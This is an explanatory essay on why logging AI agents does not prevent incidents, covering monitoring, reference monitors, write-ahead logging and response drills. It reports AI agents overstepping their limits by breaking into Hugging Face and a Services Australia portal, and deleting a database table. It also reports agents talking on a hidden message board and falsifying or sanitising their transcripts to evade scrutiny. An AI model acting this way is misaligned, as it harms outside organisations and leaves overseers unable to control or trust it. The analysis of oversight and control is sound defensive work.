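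## Why recording an incident does not stop one

Even a perfect record of the command that deleted `orders_archive` would not have saved the table. The recorder logged the database's reply 237 milliseconds after logging the command, and nobody was reading the log at the time.

A record can prevent or limit harm only if the recorder logs the event, a person or program notices the entry, somebody works out what it means, the news reaches a person with the authority to stop the agent, and that person acts. If each of these five steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A log that never missed an event would raise this only to 66%, because the other four steps could still fail.

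Software can help an organisation notice an incident. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion because an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several signals. The later steps depend more on how the organisation works.

### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI gives the sequence in its technical report:

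| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
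| July 5 | After the package repository crashed, responders found that it had an administrator-level compromise | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| July 7 | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | They stopped the evaluation, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

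The late-May observation apparently did not spread far. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

On June 27 the alert did reach responders, who correctly traced it to an evaluation. OpenAI doesn't explain why the responders let the evaluation continue. They may have thought the alert was harmless because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. But identifying the evaluation was not enough to establish whether the agents had stayed within its limits.

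On July 5 the responders acted quickly, but mainly on the repository. They repaired the weaknesses they had found, and the evaluations started again two days later. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet by another route, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. According to OpenAI, the agents behind it had trained while the first board was available. The model may therefore have been learning the behaviour while the warnings went unheeded.

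OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further. Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would probably have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had kept it off until the agents had no way out, and the short pause in July ended before then.

Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its training and testing. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who may decide to stop or restart an evaluation.

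The most useful change is probably the new rule that somebody must have a reason to let an evaluation continue. On June 27 the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the June 27 alert came two weeks ahead and did not prevent the breach. The pause also depends on people following the rule, though OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page.

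### A fast response and a slow one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, responded much faster to a similar problem. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July 2026. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

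AISI's staff had clearer evidence than OpenAI's responders did on June 27, because they could see an action against somebody outside the organisation. They also stopped all related evaluations, not just the one that caused the alert.

The hour is counted from the alert, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. It came to 19 actions in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught this after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live. A human maintainer kept the malicious code out of the project by refusing to approve it. The project's approval requirement worked as a form of enforcement even though the maintainer had no access to AISI's logs. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block actions as well as report them.

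The Australian case was far slower. In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about public spending on medicines. The model gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents tabled in parliament:

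| Event | Date in Australia | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets into the portal | 19 June (18 June in UTC) | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the access | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

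OpenAI found the access only because the Hugging Face incident led it to search billions of old training and evaluation runs. It then took about four weeks to tell Services Australia, which had not noticed anything itself. OpenAI used an email address meant for security tips from the public, and the message sat unread for a day and a half. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, says that an investigation will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, and that blocks had refused the agent's requests before it found a way in (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Refused requests like these can be an early warning if somebody is watching for them.

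The first account, OpenAI's email, was also wrong about credentials. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed any. OpenAI corrected this in a later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The extracts from that statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) list credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to replace the credentials.

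Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He is right, as long as the company marks early findings as provisional and corrects them promptly.

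Kwon also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Existing reporting duties may not cover cases like these. The Next Web notes that the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but only once a model is on the market. That excludes the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though the duty might still apply to GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it.

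### What a late alert can still prevent

The Hugging Face intrusion averaged about 163 recorded actions an hour. At that pace, agents would take about 80 actions before a 30-minute alert arrived, and about 160 before the pause if staff used the second half hour that OpenAI allows them. At the busiest day's pace, about 320 an hour, both counts would double. Most of the recorded actions failed, so these counts overstate the damage. But OpenAI's 30 minutes start when the monitor finds something, which may be well after the activity began.

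OpenAI's timeline for July 11 gives a better idea of what those minutes are worth:

- **04:38 UTC:** A Hugging Face server disclosed its internal settings to an agent for the first time.
- **05:04:** Credentials for Hugging Face's live systems appeared on the message board, where other agents could pick them up.
- **16:07:** An agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face server for the first time.

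A notification 30 minutes after the first of these events would have come at 05:08, four minutes too late to keep the credentials off the board but 11 hours before the agents began running commands on the servers. If staff had paused every agent by 05:38, they would probably have prevented the worst of the intrusion.

An alert can therefore help a lot when an attack takes many steps, but it does not help with `orders_archive`, where there was only one harmful step.

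### How a recorder differs from a reference monitor

Preventing a single harmful action requires something that checks it beforehand. James Anderson described the standard model in his *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or another resource, and allows only what the program has permission to do. Anderson set three requirements for building one, and a recorder can come close to meeting all of them:

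| Requirement | Reference monitor | Recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Every action waits for the monitor's decision | It may capture every action, but the action doesn't wait |
| Tamperproof | The programs it controls cannot change its code or its rules | It can often rely on a witness to reveal changes afterwards |
| Small enough to verify | People can analyse and test it completely | The same is possible, since recording is a simple job |

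Even a recorder that met all three requirements perfectly would lack the power to refuse an action.

The second requirement is also stricter for a monitor. If somebody alters a log, the company may still have another copy when it finds out, but if somebody alters a monitor's rules, the table may be gone by then. OpenAI's monitoring tool was less isolated than it should have been. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on July 19 the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors. It doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool.

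An AI approver can refuse an action, but it fails the third requirement because nobody can examine a large model thoroughly enough to be sure what it will allow. A short fixed rule is safer for the few actions that would do permanent damage. The approver can then judge the many actions that are too varied for fixed rules.

A reference monitor cannot stop a harmful action that the agent has permission to take. The mail-order company's database checked the delete command and allowed it because the agent was using an administrator's account. Surapani and colleagues argue that software should check each tool call against what the person delegated for that task, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. An order to "tidy up" does not obviously include permission to delete. They consider runtime enforcement one of the main unsolved problems in the field, along with limiting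 the combined effect of a series of actions that are each acceptable on their own.

### When an action has to wait for its record

Logging can prevent an action in one design. The tool executor sends a record of the action to the log, and sends the command only after the log confirms that the record is safely stored.

The idea is older than AI agents. Many databases write each change to a log before they alter the stored data, so they can recover after a crash. Windows has an optional setting that shuts the computer down if it can no longer record security events.

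The design guarantees that every action has a record, as long as the executor is the only route to the tools, but it does not make the actions safer. The executor would have recorded the command to delete `orders_archive`, received confirmation that the record was stored, and then deleted the table.

The delay depends on where the record has to go. Consider a job of 60 actions, one after another:

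| What each action waits for | Total delay |
|---|---|
| A recorder on the same machine, at 48 microseconds per record (the time Agent Flight Recorder took) | About 3 milliseconds |
| A separate log server that replies in 50 milliseconds | 3 seconds |
| An outside witness that accepts one fingerprint a minute | About an hour |

The separate server is a reasonable default. Waiting for the witness makes sense only for rare actions that nobody can undo.

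Outages are a bigger problem. If the log server works 99.9% of the time, the agent will be unable to act for about nine hours a year. Some of those hours could come at a bad time, such as when the agent has taken a website down for maintenance and has not yet restored it. The company should decide in advance on a short list of actions the agent may take without a confirmed record. The list might include restoring a service or cancelling a command that has not yet taken effect.

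With a small change, the same design can also stop harmful actions. The log can withhold its confirmation for certain commands until a person or a rule has checked the record. Alternatively, the company can impose a waiting period. If the database had hidden `orders_archive` for 30 days before deleting it permanently, the accountant would have found it missing on day 21 and the company could have restored it, even if nobody had judged the command correctly on 9 June. A waiting period requires extra storage, and the company would need a separate procedure for personal data that it must legally erase sooner.

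### Whether logs give false assurance

A common objection to extensive logging is that it makes an agent seem safer than it is. Managers may count the log as a safeguard and give the agent more freedom. Record-keeping laws can encourage this, since a company can keep every required record without anyone reading them. OpenAI's experience supports the objection, since the intrusion happened even though the company had monitoring tools, alerts and staff on call.

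Recording an incident does not stop it, but nobody can judge a control without records of what it did or would have done. OpenAI's auto-review system uses a second model to check risky commands before they run. The system was not part of the ExploitGym evaluation, but OpenAI later tried it on stored runs from the incident. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI was testing its own product, so outsiders should repeat the experiment before relying on the result. The test depended on the stored runs, and OpenAI would not have discovered the Australian access without old transcripts to search.

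Both arguments are sound, and they suggest that a company should treat its log as evidence about its safeguards rather than as a safeguard. The more informative figure for a manager is the time the company takes to stop an agent that has broken a limit. The company can measure this with unannounced drills, in which an agent attempts a harmless but forbidden action and somebody times the response. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. A drill should continue until somebody has stopped the agent, because OpenAI's response on June 27 would have passed a test that ended with the alert.

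### Whether being recorded deters anyone

A log could also prevent harm by deterring those it records. There is little evidence that this works on agents, and in two cases agents responded to the prospect of scrutiny by concealing what they had done. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents falsified their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. In the British case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody publicly questioned its code proposal.

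These examples come from investigations of misconduct, so they would not include an agent that held back because it expected someone to read the log. Testing whether agents do this would take an experiment that gives them the same tasks with and without a notice that people review their actions. Neither OpenAI nor AISI reports having run one. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the original rate when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its coding product. Those instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, so the result is stronger evidence about the effect of clear limits than about the effect of recording.

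The evidence on whether recording people changes their behavior is mixed. Police body cameras are among the best-studied examples. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force and Citizens' Complaints Against the Police* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2015) found that officers in Rialto, a small Californian city, used force about half as often on shifts with cameras as on shifts without them. *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) covered more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C., and found no detectable effect on use of force or complaints.

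When recording does influence people, it is probably because they expect someone to read the log and act on it. An office manager who knows that the log records who lends out an administrator's password might hesitate to lend it. The agent that receives the password has no job or reputation to lose, so the company would do better to give the agent an account that cannot delete tables.
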